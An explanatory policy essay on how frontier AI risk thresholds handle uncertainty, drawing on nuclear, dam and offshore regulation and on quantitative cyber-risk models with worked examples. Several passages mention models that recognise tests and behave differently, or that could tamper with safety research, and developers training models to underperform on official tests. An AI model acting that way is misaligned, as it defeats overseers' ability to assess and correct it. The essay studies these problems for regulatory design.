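A regulator can choose a numeric limit and the statistic to compare with it together, by calculating that statistic for facilities it already considers safe enough. According to the NRC's *Issue 199*, the agency did this in the 1990s for the earthquake that a new reactor must be able to withstand. Using 29 existing sites in the central and eastern United States, it set a median probability of 1 in 100,000 per year that shaking would exceed the design level. By 2004, preliminary results from newer ground motion models had raised the figure for the same sites to 6 or 7 in 100,000. If the NRC had kept the old limit but used the new models, it would have held new reactors to a probability six or seven times lower than that of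 the existing plants on which it had based the limit.

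## What current frontier AI thresholds say about uncertainty

Regulators of reactors and dams set a numeric risk target and then have to choose a statistic to compare with it. For frontier AI, lawmakers and developers have mostly set no limit on the probability of harm. They usually define thresholds by what a model can do, and they express uncertainty in words such as "significantly" or "strong argument".

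Frontier models are the most capable ones at any given time, so the category moves as models improve.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, at which a developer has to add safety measures. A risk threshold limits how likely a stated harm may be. Much of the current discussion starts from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Its example of a risk threshold limits how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

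They prefer risk thresholds in principle because people care about harm, and a capability may turn out to be harmless. Risk thresholds also let a company use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for very different dangers. If the company fixes a limit in advance, it will find it harder to decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and although companies know what their models can do, governments know more about who might misuse them. The paper therefore recommends that a company use a risk threshold to decide where to set its capability thresholds, and then test its models against the capability thresholds.

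Deriving a capability threshold from a risk target moves the uncertainty to an earlier step without removing it. Suppose a company will accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that its model enables a catastrophic attack, and expects one serious attempt every five years. It can then allow each attempt a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, and it sets its capability threshold at the level of help that would give attackers that chance. But if the true rate of attempts could be ten times higher or lower, the permitted chance of success ranges from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200. The company still has to choose a value from that range, and readers can't tell from the finished capability threshold how cautious the choice was.

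Koessler and colleagues want a margin of safety that grows with the severity and irreversibility of the harm. They don't specify its size, a compliance statistic or a confidence level. They also want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A company that exceeded a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

They also raise the problem of what to count. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, they suggest limiting the absolute increase that AI causes, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But it is unclear whether the starting point should include the AI systems that competitors already sell. If it does, each company can call its own contribution small.

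### Rules in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. This compute threshold is easy to check but only loosely related to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to decide which models need a closer look.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code is voluntary. Developers who sign it commit to specifying "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and using them to decide whether to proceed. They normally define these criteria as tiers of capability, and may add estimates of risk.

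The code requires a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties, such as tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, but the margin only has to be "appropriate". Developers must estimate the probability and severity of harm, and may express the result as a probability distribution or as a word such as "moderate". The code doesn't specify a confidence level or which statistic to use when judging compliance. One company could compare a 95th percentile with its limit while another compared an expert's overall impression, and both could be following the code.

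California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines the harm more precisely, as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. HSE's limit for disasters at British industrial sites starts at almost the same number of deaths, but it also sets a frequency. SB 53 covers any "foreseeable and material risk" of such an incident and gives no probability.

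California requires large developers to publish a framework that explains their own thresholds, so companies there choose most of the limits, as they do on the Norwegian shelf. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* treats company frameworks as a foundation for complying with SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Any gap in how the companies treat uncertainty therefore carries over into the regulation.

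### What the companies have written

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) collects the wording of several companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. The table gives four of these and a threshold for chemical and biological weapons from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

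| Developer | Part of the threshold | What a tester would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | How reliably it has to succeed |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | How much harm, and how to estimate it |
| Amazon | "Material uplift" for a moderately skilled attacker | How much help is material |
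| Microsoft | "Meaningful uplift" for a low- to medium-skilled attacker | How much help is meaningful |
| Anthropic | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training | How much help is significant |

None of these thresholds includes a probability or a confidence level. Google DeepMind comes closest to naming a statistic, because "expected harm" normally refers to a mean, but it gives no number to compare that mean with. Meta defines its cyber thresholds by outcomes, such as large-scale fraud, rather than by capabilities alone. Jackson and colleagues found that Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk but had not yet specified thresholds for it.

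Capability thresholds need a confidence level too. Suppose a laboratory gives a model 20 attempts at breaking into a test network, and it fails every time. The 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 14%. Even if the true rate were only 2%, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A laboratory that reports "the model cannot do this" after 20 failures is making a statistical claim without giving its confidence level. The bound also assumes that the testers got the best performance out of the model, and repeating the same kind of attempt can't show whether they did.

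Anthropic's policy sets different standards of proof for different claims. A model can cross the threshold for automating AI research if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the previous rate, and it is "plausible" that automation caused much of the increase. A developer should then make a "strong argument" that risk is under control. Because the first standard is easier to meet than the second, the policy favours caution, as does a groundwater rule that requires proof that a site is clean. But Anthropic doesn't define either term numerically, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

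The "strong argument" standard is also mainly a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it for some threats but won't promise to follow all of its industry recommendations if competitors don't, because less careful developers would then determine the pace of development. It commits to holding itself to the standard if it clearly leads in developing highly capable models. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what competitors did.

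The change makes the choice of starting point important. If five developers each add a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, each can argue that the other four cause most of the danger, but the combined yearly chance is about 1 in 200. Anthropic addresses this partly by committing to report absolute risk as well. It also requires approval from its board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if a decision depends heavily on comparison with competitors.

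Anthropic once used a numeric margin. Its first policy, from 2023, called for tests that would give warning before a model crossed a threshold, with a buffer of a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that it had relied on rough predictions because its techniques could not give confident ones.

### Risk ratings in words

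Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the overall risk from the company's models in four areas. It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk of sabotage by a model "very low but not negligible". It also rated as "very low but not negligible" the risk that someone would use a model to make known types of chemical or biological weapons. For novel types, the rating was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

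The last rating resembles the Bureau of Reclamation's pairing of a dam's estimated risk with a judgement of confidence, but the Bureau links each combination to an action. Anthropic doesn't publish numeric ranges for its words, so one reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report on automated research, with access to some unpublished material. In the updated version of its review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. This suggests that Anthropic expressed more confidence than its published evidence justified, but it doesn't show that the risk was higher than Anthropic claimed.

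*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". The change followed cybersecurity incidents. According to a report carried by the brokerage Webull, Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose the more cautious rating because it was less certain.

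That is a sensible use of judgement, and it shows that uncertainty can affect Anthropic's ratings. Norway's offshore industry also penalises weak knowledge, but its rule sets the penalty in advance. An outsider can't tell how much more uncertainty would have led Anthropic to raise the rating again, or whether a higher rating would have changed any decision.

### A quantitative model of cyberattacks

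Some researchers have tried to estimate harm directly. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. For each, the expected damage per year is

number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

They split an attack's chance of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. An attacker might have to get into a network, gain more privileges, move to other machines and then encrypt the files. Each step's probability assumes the earlier ones succeeded, and the attack works only if every step does.

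Small improvements at each step of an attack can therefore greatly increase expected damage. An attack that must succeed at five steps, each with a 60% chance of success, works about 8% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 80%, the attack works about 33% of the time. If AI also doubles the number of attacks, expected damage rises more than eightfold.

The researchers first used historical data and case studies to estimate damage without useful AI. They then linked each factor to one of two benchmarks, standard tests of what a model can do. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They asked what value each factor would have if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

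The results cover two levels of AI. The first, "state of the art", is the AI of October 2025, when leading models solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, so it understates what attackers could do with the models of late 2026. The second is an AI system that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. Both sets of results assume that attackers have full access to the system's dangerous abilities, with no working safeguards.

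Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, in which skilled criminals encrypt a small company's files and demand a ransom. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make about 50 sets of estimates. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed the results and estimated again.

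This takes weeks or months, so the researchers used five simulated experts for the full set of scenarios. Each expert was the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as a specialist with a particular background. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The researchers used a procedure from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) to turn each range into a probability distribution, then combined the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. Each run uses one randomly chosen expert's distributions, so the results reflect both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts.

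In this method a "best guess" is the most likely value, which can be far below the mean. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers used a distribution with

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If a quantity's lowest possible value is 10, its most likely value is 20 and its highest is 150, its mean is 40. For three such independent quantities, the mean of their product is eight times the product of their most likely values. An analyst who multiplied the experts' most likely values would therefore greatly understate the expected damage.

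### How much the experts disagreed

The main results are ratios of mean damage with AI to mean damage without it. A bar around each ratio shows the middle half of the distribution for damage with AI. The AI of October 2025 raised mean damage in seven of the nine scenarios.

A ratio can't be compared with a limit on the absolute increase, which is the kind Koessler and colleagues recommend. If AI doubles the damage from two kinds of attack, one costing $1 million a year and the other $1 billion, the ratio is the same for both, although the second increase is a thousand times larger.

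The choice of statistic would matter a great deal. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' mean was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results. A regulator who used the median instead would get a much lower figure from the same experts.

Whether the experts were human or simulated mattered even more. For the same scenario, simulated experts gave probabilities within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues report that these differences compounded, so the estimated increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten, which is larger than the gap between the median and the 95th percentile in the opening example. Human experts were also less certain about more capable AI, which is reasonable for systems nobody has seen, while the simulated experts showed no clear pattern.

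In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the AI of October 2025 apparently lowered the risk. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those estimated without AI, and this alone can reduce a mean. For example, the range above, if estimated without AI, has a most likely value of 20 and a mean of 40. If an estimator thinks AI raises the most likely value to 22 but gives a range of only 15 to 29, the mean falls to 22, and the risk seems to fall by almost half because the estimator was more confident.

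This is a serious weakness in any test based on the mean, because a company that wants to pass has a reason to report narrow ranges.

Murray and colleagues tried to check whether the human experts' ranges were sensible. An expert who disagrees with everyone else should usually give a wider range, so they measured the correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and the expert's distance from the group's average. It varied from 0.08, almost no relationship, to 0.8, and averaged 0.38. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure.

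Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the experts were right, because the whole group could be wrong. Attackers rarely publish their failures and companies often conceal successful attacks, so there is little data to check the estimates against. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

### Is a numerical test possible yet?

Critics argue that capability thresholds give a false sense of assurance. Murray and colleagues object that a company can't know how much its safeguards reduce risk, or show that they are sufficient, unless it measures risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies often treat a capability score as the result of a risk model when it is an input. Two models with the same score can pose very different risks if one is available to anyone and the other only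 to vetted users.

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five combine estimates of probability with requirements that apply whatever the estimate, such as the rule that no single failure in an aircraft may be catastrophic. They suggest that AI developers should build risk models, independent experts should audit them, and regulators should compare the results with limits set in advance. They leave those limits to policymakers. They also doubt that AI developers can yet give firm guarantees that don't rely on probability estimates, because training produces models whose inner workings even their developers don't fully understand.

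*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos and colleagues, connects the two kinds of threshold. It recommends that a company first decide how much risk it will tolerate, then work out which safeguards it needs at each level of capability, and how well they must perform, to stay within that tolerance. Testers can check capability and safeguard performance directly, but linking them to the tolerated risk still requires a risk model like the one for cyberattacks.

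Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative "even while accounting for uncertainty", so that people can see when a model is getting close. They propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked causes in which each link has a probability that new evidence can change. Suppose analysts see a 20% chance that a model greatly improves phishing emails. A trial then gives a positive result, which they would expect 80% of the time if the model does and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The updated probability is

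(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67%.

The calculation shows exactly how the evidence changed the estimate, but not whether 67% is enough to trigger new safeguards. Jackson and colleagues deliberately offer a method instead of a definitive threshold.

Developers argue that the available evidence is too weak for a strict numerical test. Anthropic has written that ruling out its former threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In its current policy, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Unlike a valve, a capable model might also recognise a test and behave differently, or tamper with the research that people use to assess it. Anthropic calls for very high standards of evidence once models could do this.

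This is a strong case against approving or banning a model because an estimate falls just on one side of a threshold. Expert groups' estimates differ by a factor of ten, so the choice of experts could decide the result. It is a much weaker case against publishing estimates and ranges. A company that calls a risk "very low" has already judged its probability, and leaving out the number doesn't make that judgement better founded.

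Numbers also make disagreements easier to resolve. Murray and colleagues published their numbers partly so that other experts could identify which ones they dispute. When METR rejected Anthropic's case for "very low" risk, readers could compare the arguments, but they couldn't tell from the ratings whether the two organisations' estimates differed by a factor of two or a thousand.

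## Which conventions could transfer to frontier AI

Regulators developed their conventions for systems such as valves, aircraft and dams, and each convention depends on some feature of those systems. A confidence bound requires relevant failure data and a system that stays the same while engineers collect it. Multiplying failure rates works only if the parts fail independently. A mean or percentile from a risk model is of little use unless the model includes most of the ways an accident could happen. All the conventions also require an assessor who can't adjust the result to suit themselves. These conditions can hold for some parts of a frontier AI system, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but they rarely hold for the whole system.

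### Failure data from models that keep changing

Suppose a regulator limits catastrophic misuse of a developer's leading model to 0.01 events per year. The developer would need about 300 comparable system-years without an event to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below this limit, according to the zero-failure formula used in functional safety.

Frontier models don't stay comparable for long. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists results for two Anthropic models from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed the attack in none of its ten runs. Mythos Preview, released in April, completed it in six of ten. Several months without an incident from Opus 4.6 would have been poor evidence about Mythos Preview. If a developer replaced its leading model every three months, 300 system-years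 would cover 1,200 models.

Counting users instead of years doesn't solve the problem. A million people may use the same model, and once one of them discovers a weakness, the rest can exploit it.

The tests go out of date too. The best score on Cybench, one of the benchmarks behind Murray and colleagues' estimates, rose from 55% in October 2025 to about 93% by July 2026. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench because it could no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Incident records are also incomplete. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that companies don't have to report to the main AI incident databases.

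Data on individual safeguards are much easier to get. A tester can send 300 forbidden requests to a filter, and if it blocks them all, the tester has 95% confidence that the filter lets through no more than about 1% of requests like those. But real attackers may send different kinds of requests.

### Attackers look for weaknesses

Unlike a faulty valve, an attacker looks for the moment when a failure would do the most harm. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who, in early 2025, gave an AI coding agent a false cover story and used it to extort 17 organisations in a month. By November 2025, Anthropic had reported an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work.

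People who choose their methods this way can defeat safeguards that look independent. Suppose two safeguards each let through 10% of attempts. If they fail independently, 1% of attempts get past both. If half of the attempts that beat the first also beat the second, 5% get past both. Attackers have a strong incentive to look for methods that beat both.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes how developers can use confidence bounds to estimate rates of harm, but warns that the results are sensitive to biased data and to the assumptions that events are independent and occur at a constant rate. Deliberate misuse can violate both assumptions. For example, Murray and colleagues note that the ransomware group Cl0p was once known for both encrypting and stealing its victims' data but increasingly just steals it.

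### Scenarios missing from the model

Risk models for AI are still far from complete. When engineers combine several routes to an accident, they normally add a "leak" term, the probability of an accident by a route that nobody has modelled. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges this but sets the term to zero for simplicity. It also acknowledges that its choice of scenarios favours historically common attacks, and that it probably underestimates the total risk if rare attacks can be extremely damaging. These simplifications are reasonable in early research, but in a compliance test they would treat every unmodelled route as impossible.

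Some dangers can be modelled more completely than others. Anterola and colleagues produced illustrative figures for cyberattacks but found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold for biological weapons. Most existing tests cover planning and laboratory knowledge, and there are no agreed tests for the later physical stages. An attacker may also have several ways to complete a stage. If three independent routes each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 3%, so an analyst who models only one route would underestimate the risk by a factor of about three.

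### Experts in place of data

Where records are missing, developers have to rely on expert judgement, which can be wrong in either direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a randomised trial that measured how much language models helped people with laboratory tasks. The median forecast was a 27% improvement in performance, and the actual improvement was 5%. A regulator who had added a safety margin to those forecasts would have raised an estimate that was already too high. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions, did better than specialists in biosecurity and virology. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

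*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist estimated a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. This rose to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A median can't replace a mean, because it would stay the same even if the experts above it gave much higher estimates.

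At least one AI risk estimate already has most of what a compliance test would need. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for yearly deaths from epidemics caused by lone attackers. Eleven reviewers gave similar medians, but all the forecasts were very uncertain, so the choice of percentile could matter more than the choice of expert. For cyberattacks, the choice of expert may matter more, because Murray and colleagues' human and simulated experts could differ by more than a factor of ten.

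### Assessors and models that recognise tests

Ziosi and colleagues cite research that found many early "external" AI audits were only partly independent. The developer chose and paid the auditor, defined the scope, and in some cases could block publication of bad results. They also warn that testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than real users will.

Some models can also tell whether they are being evaluated and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A thousand tests of such a model might give a very precise estimate of how it behaves in tests, but running more wouldn't show how it behaves outside them.

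Some published AI assessments don't state a confidence level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer whose example shows safeguards reducing a risk score from 49 to 5 on a 64-point scale. The developer gave no confidence level and didn't explain why a score of 5 was acceptable. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* recommends confidence bounds, but one of its examples passes a system without one because its risk score of 0.18 is below the threshold of 0.25. If that score were a failure rate based on 9 failures in 50 tests, its 95% upper confidence bound would be about 0.29, and the system would fail.

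### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often someone will use its model to carry out a particular kind of catastrophic attack. The yearly frequency is

attempts per year × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the attack then succeeds.

The developer's analysts make these estimates, which are invented for illustration:

| Factor | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
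| Attempts per year | 10 | 30 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the attack then succeeds | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The factors are independent and lognormal. Dividing the logarithm of each ratio (3, 5 and 10) by 1.645 gives standard deviations of 0.668, 0.978 and 1.400 on the logarithmic scale. The squares add, so the standard deviation for the product is

σ = √(0.668² + 0.978² + 1.400²) = 1.834.

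The results are

median = 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year,

mean = 0.001 × exp(1.834² / 2) = 0.0054 per year,

95th percentile = 0.001 × exp(1.645 × 1.834) = 0.020 per year.

With a limit of 0.01 per year, the model passes on the median and the mean but fails on the 95th percentile. The analysts' distribution gives a chance of just under 90% that the true frequency is within the limit.

### The effect of a rival model

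These estimates assume that few attackers get past the safeguards. Suppose one analyst thinks that someone will publish a method that works in 60% of attempts. The means of the other two factors are 12.5 attempts and 0.027, so this rival risk model gives a mean of

12.5 × 0.6 × 0.027 ≈ 0.2 attacks per year.

If the team gives the rival a weight of 5%, the overall mean is

0.95 × 0.0054 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.015 per year,

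which is above the limit. The other statistics change much less:

| Statistic | Original estimate | With 5% weight on the rival | Against a limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | Passes both times |
| 85th percentile | 0.0067 | 0.0094 | Passes both times |
| Mean | 0.0054 | 0.015 | Passes, then fails |
| 95th percentile | 0.020 | 0.041 | Fails both times |
| Chance of being within the limit | 90% | 86% | |

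The rival has only 5% of the weight but contributes two-thirds of the mean. Any weight above about 2.4% would put the mean over the limit, and nobody could show that the right weight is 3% rather than 2%.

Whether a model passes can depend on who happens to be on the expert panel. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives every expert equal weight. If one expert out of nine believed the rival estimate and the rest believed the original, the mean would be 0.027 and the model would fail. With one dissenter out of fifty, the mean would be 0.0093 and the model would pass. A regulator who uses the mean therefore has to control who is on the panel and how their views are combined.

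### A mean with a margin for omitted risks

Of the statistics in the table, only the mean led to a different conclusion when the analysts took the published method seriously. Using the mean also lets a regulator add up the risks from several kinds of attack. A margin could then cover the attacks that nobody has modelled. Koessler and colleagues recommend a margin but don't say how large it should be.

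NASA-funded research by Benjamin and colleagues offers possible sizes for the omitted risk, though applying them to AI is an extrapolation. Their most lenient ratio for a new system sets the omitted risk equal to the calculated risk. It assumes familiar technology and little time pressure, which hardly describes frontier AI. That ratio would still halve the permitted calculated mean to 0.005, and the example would fail even without the rival. The ratio of 4, for new technology developed under significant time pressure, would reduce the permitted mean to 0.002.

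The best objection is that these ratios come mainly from rockets, which became safer as engineers fixed one fault after another. A new AI model may bring new faults, and attackers adapt to fixes. The right margin could be much larger, or it could be smaller if analysts have already included pessimistic alternatives in the mean. Some margin is clearly better than none, which is what developers get when they leave out the leak term, but its size would be largely a policy choice.

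### An upper percentile, alone or with the mean

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* aims to support claims such as being "90% confident" that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion. To meet a safety limit, a developer would instead need to be 90% confident that the damage will stay below the limit. A developer could fail this test because its estimate is too uncertain, even if the central estimate is below the limit, which gives it a reason to study the risk before release. Murray and colleagues found that estimates almost always became more uncertain as AI became more capable, so developers would usually need more evidence for more capable models.

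In the example, however, the 85th percentile stays within the limit even though the rival nearly triples the mean. Limiting both the mean and a percentile would address this. Some experts have recommended such a rule for hazardous waste sites, but applying it to AI is an inference from their reasoning. If the regulator limits the mean to 0.01 and the 95th percentile to 0.025, the original estimate passes both tests, and the version with 5% weight on the rival fails both. If the developer reduces the rival's weight to 2%, the mean falls to 0.0093 and passes, but the 95th percentile is 0.027 and narrowly fails. The percentile limit therefore makes it harder for a developer to pass by slightly reducing the rival's weight.

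The developer in this example would also have failed a stricter limit on the mean alone, such as 0.009, and the regulator would have to justify only one number. Two limits are most useful if the regulator expects developers to adjust their estimates until they barely pass.

### A prescribed method

Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds with a shared measurement procedure. For cyberattacks, every developer would run the same test with the same software, the same computing budget and a number of runs fixed in advance. This would stop a developer from passing just by choosing a more favourable method, as the Dutch rules do for hazardous sites, and would let outsiders compare companies.

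Anterola and colleagues also calculate expected damage, mainly to illustrate the approach. Starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, they calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access allows. But the 90% confidence interval for the starting estimate is $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the added damage scales with it. The permitted access could therefore be anywhere from about 7.4% to 0.74%, before accounting for errors in the other assumptions. The researchers acknowledge that they use single values instead of distributions and ignore some links between types of attack.

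One of their conclusions doesn't depend on precise numbers. For every starting figure in their range, public access without enough safeguards would add more than $1 billion in damage. They leave out AI's benefits for defenders, but find that this holds even if defenders cancel all the added damage from common attacks such as phishing. The Bureau of Reclamation's dam near an active fault was a similar case, since the whole plausible range was far above the guideline. A prescribed model could support such decisions well before it could reliably distinguish 0.009 from 0.011.

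The main argument against a prescribed model is that it would quickly go out of date. The Dutch government could use the same failure frequencies for decades because storage tanks changed slowly, but Cybench lost most of its value as a test in under a year. If a legally required method took two years to revise, every developer could get the same wrong answer from it.

### Confidence bounds on measurable parts

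A regulator could now require confidence bounds on rates that testers can measure repeatedly, such as how often a filter fails or a model completes an attack. Claims about these rates are easy to check and don't require estimating how many terrorists there are.

The choice between a lower and an upper confidence bound matters a great deal. Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards when the lower bound on a model's rate of completing the test attack is above zero. They calculate it with the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact method for success rates. A single success always puts this bound above zero, so the rule is the same as requiring stronger safeguards after one success. Whether the rule triggers safeguards therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing every run in a test of ten, but only an 8% chance in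 a test of fifty.

Using an upper bound would require the developer to show that the model is safe. If a model fails all ten runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still 26%. Anterola and colleagues list models with ten failures in ten runs as having a success rate below 5%, which ten failures can't establish.

Measuring one part well also leaves most of the uncertainty about the total risk. In the worked example, if testers knew that exactly 1% of attempts get past the safeguards, the 95th percentile would fall from 0.020 to 0.013, still above the limit. Murray and colleagues similarly found that no single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty in their results. Bounds on parts are therefore useful as inputs and minimum requirements, but they can't replace an estimate of the total risk.

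### Requirements that hold whatever the number

Touzet and colleagues want AI regulation to include fixed requirements like those in other industries. To meet the strongest of these, developers would need AI systems that they can prove are safe, which Touzet and colleagues consider an urgent subject for research.

A weaker requirement could adapt aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. The defeat of one safeguard would not be allowed to make a catastrophic attack possible, and two safeguards would count as one unless the developer shows that the same method is unlikely to defeat both. Touzet and colleagues do not propose this requirement, which is inferred from aviation. It would address the rival model directly, and nobody would have to decide whether a published method deserves a weight of 2% or 5%.

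The difficulty is proving independence. Two filters trained on similar data may miss the same requests, much as separately written programs failed on the same inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The requirement would also rule out openly releasing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any sufficiently dangerous system, because users could remove its built-in safeguards. People would disagree about whether that is a serious drawback or the purpose of the rule.

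### A separate confidence rating

Dam engineers and Norwegian oil companies rate the evidence behind an estimate separately from the estimate itself. With a similar rating for AI, readers would know that the figure of 0.0054 in the example rests on three guesses. Ersdal defines knowledge as strong when different teams choose their own methods and get the same answer, which AI developers could test. Present knowledge of AI-enabled cyberattacks is weak by that standard.

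A confidence rating with no consequences would be easy to ignore, but if low confidence meant automatic failure, almost every new frontier model might fail, including harmless ones. The Bureau of Reclamation usually responds to low confidence by studying the dam further, but the dam already exists and people live below it. An AI developer can do the study before release, so low confidence could reasonably lead to a delay or to access for a small group of vetted users.

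### Gaming and the burden of doubt

Every option gives a developer some way to improve the result without reducing the risk. The suggestions in this table are inferences from how the rules work:

| Option | How a developer could game it | Who should bear the burden of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean with a margin | Leave out rival models, or claim to be under little time pressure | Developer for the calculated risk, regulator for the margin |
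| Upper percentile | Report narrow ranges | Developer |
| Limits on both | Adjust the ranges until both figures just pass | Developer |
| Prescribed method | Train the model to do badly on the official test | Regulator for the method, developer for the model's performance |
| Confidence bounds on parts | Run few tests, choose easy ones, or repeat them until one set passes | Developer |
| Fixed requirements | Count two similar filters as separate safeguards | Developer |
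| Confidence rating | Choose reviewers who already agree | Developer, with an independent assessor giving the rating |

Koessler and colleagues recognise that risk thresholds encourage developers to produce low estimates. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, and that different assessors estimate different steps of an attack. Splitting the work makes it harder for any one assessor to aim for a particular total. But an assessor who sees only one step may not notice that a single method defeats two safeguards, so an independent reviewer still has to check the whole risk model.

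Ziosi and colleagues list ways to make assessors more independent. Developers could pay into a common fund instead of hiring their own auditors, regulators could assign auditors in rotation, and auditors could have a legal right to publish critical findings. These measures matter more than the choice between the 90th and 95th percentiles, because a developer that controls the inputs can probably meet either.

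The burden of doubt can also differ between factors. A developer knows its own model and safeguards best, but it profits from releasing the model, so it should have to justify its estimates about them. Governments usually know more about potential attackers. In the worked example, the regulator could prescribe the distribution for the number of attempts and require the developer to use independent tests to support its estimate of the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards. Neither side knows much about the chance that an attack then succeeds, which is the most uncertain of the three factors. The regulator could choose an independent panel to estimate that chance, and then publish every member's range.
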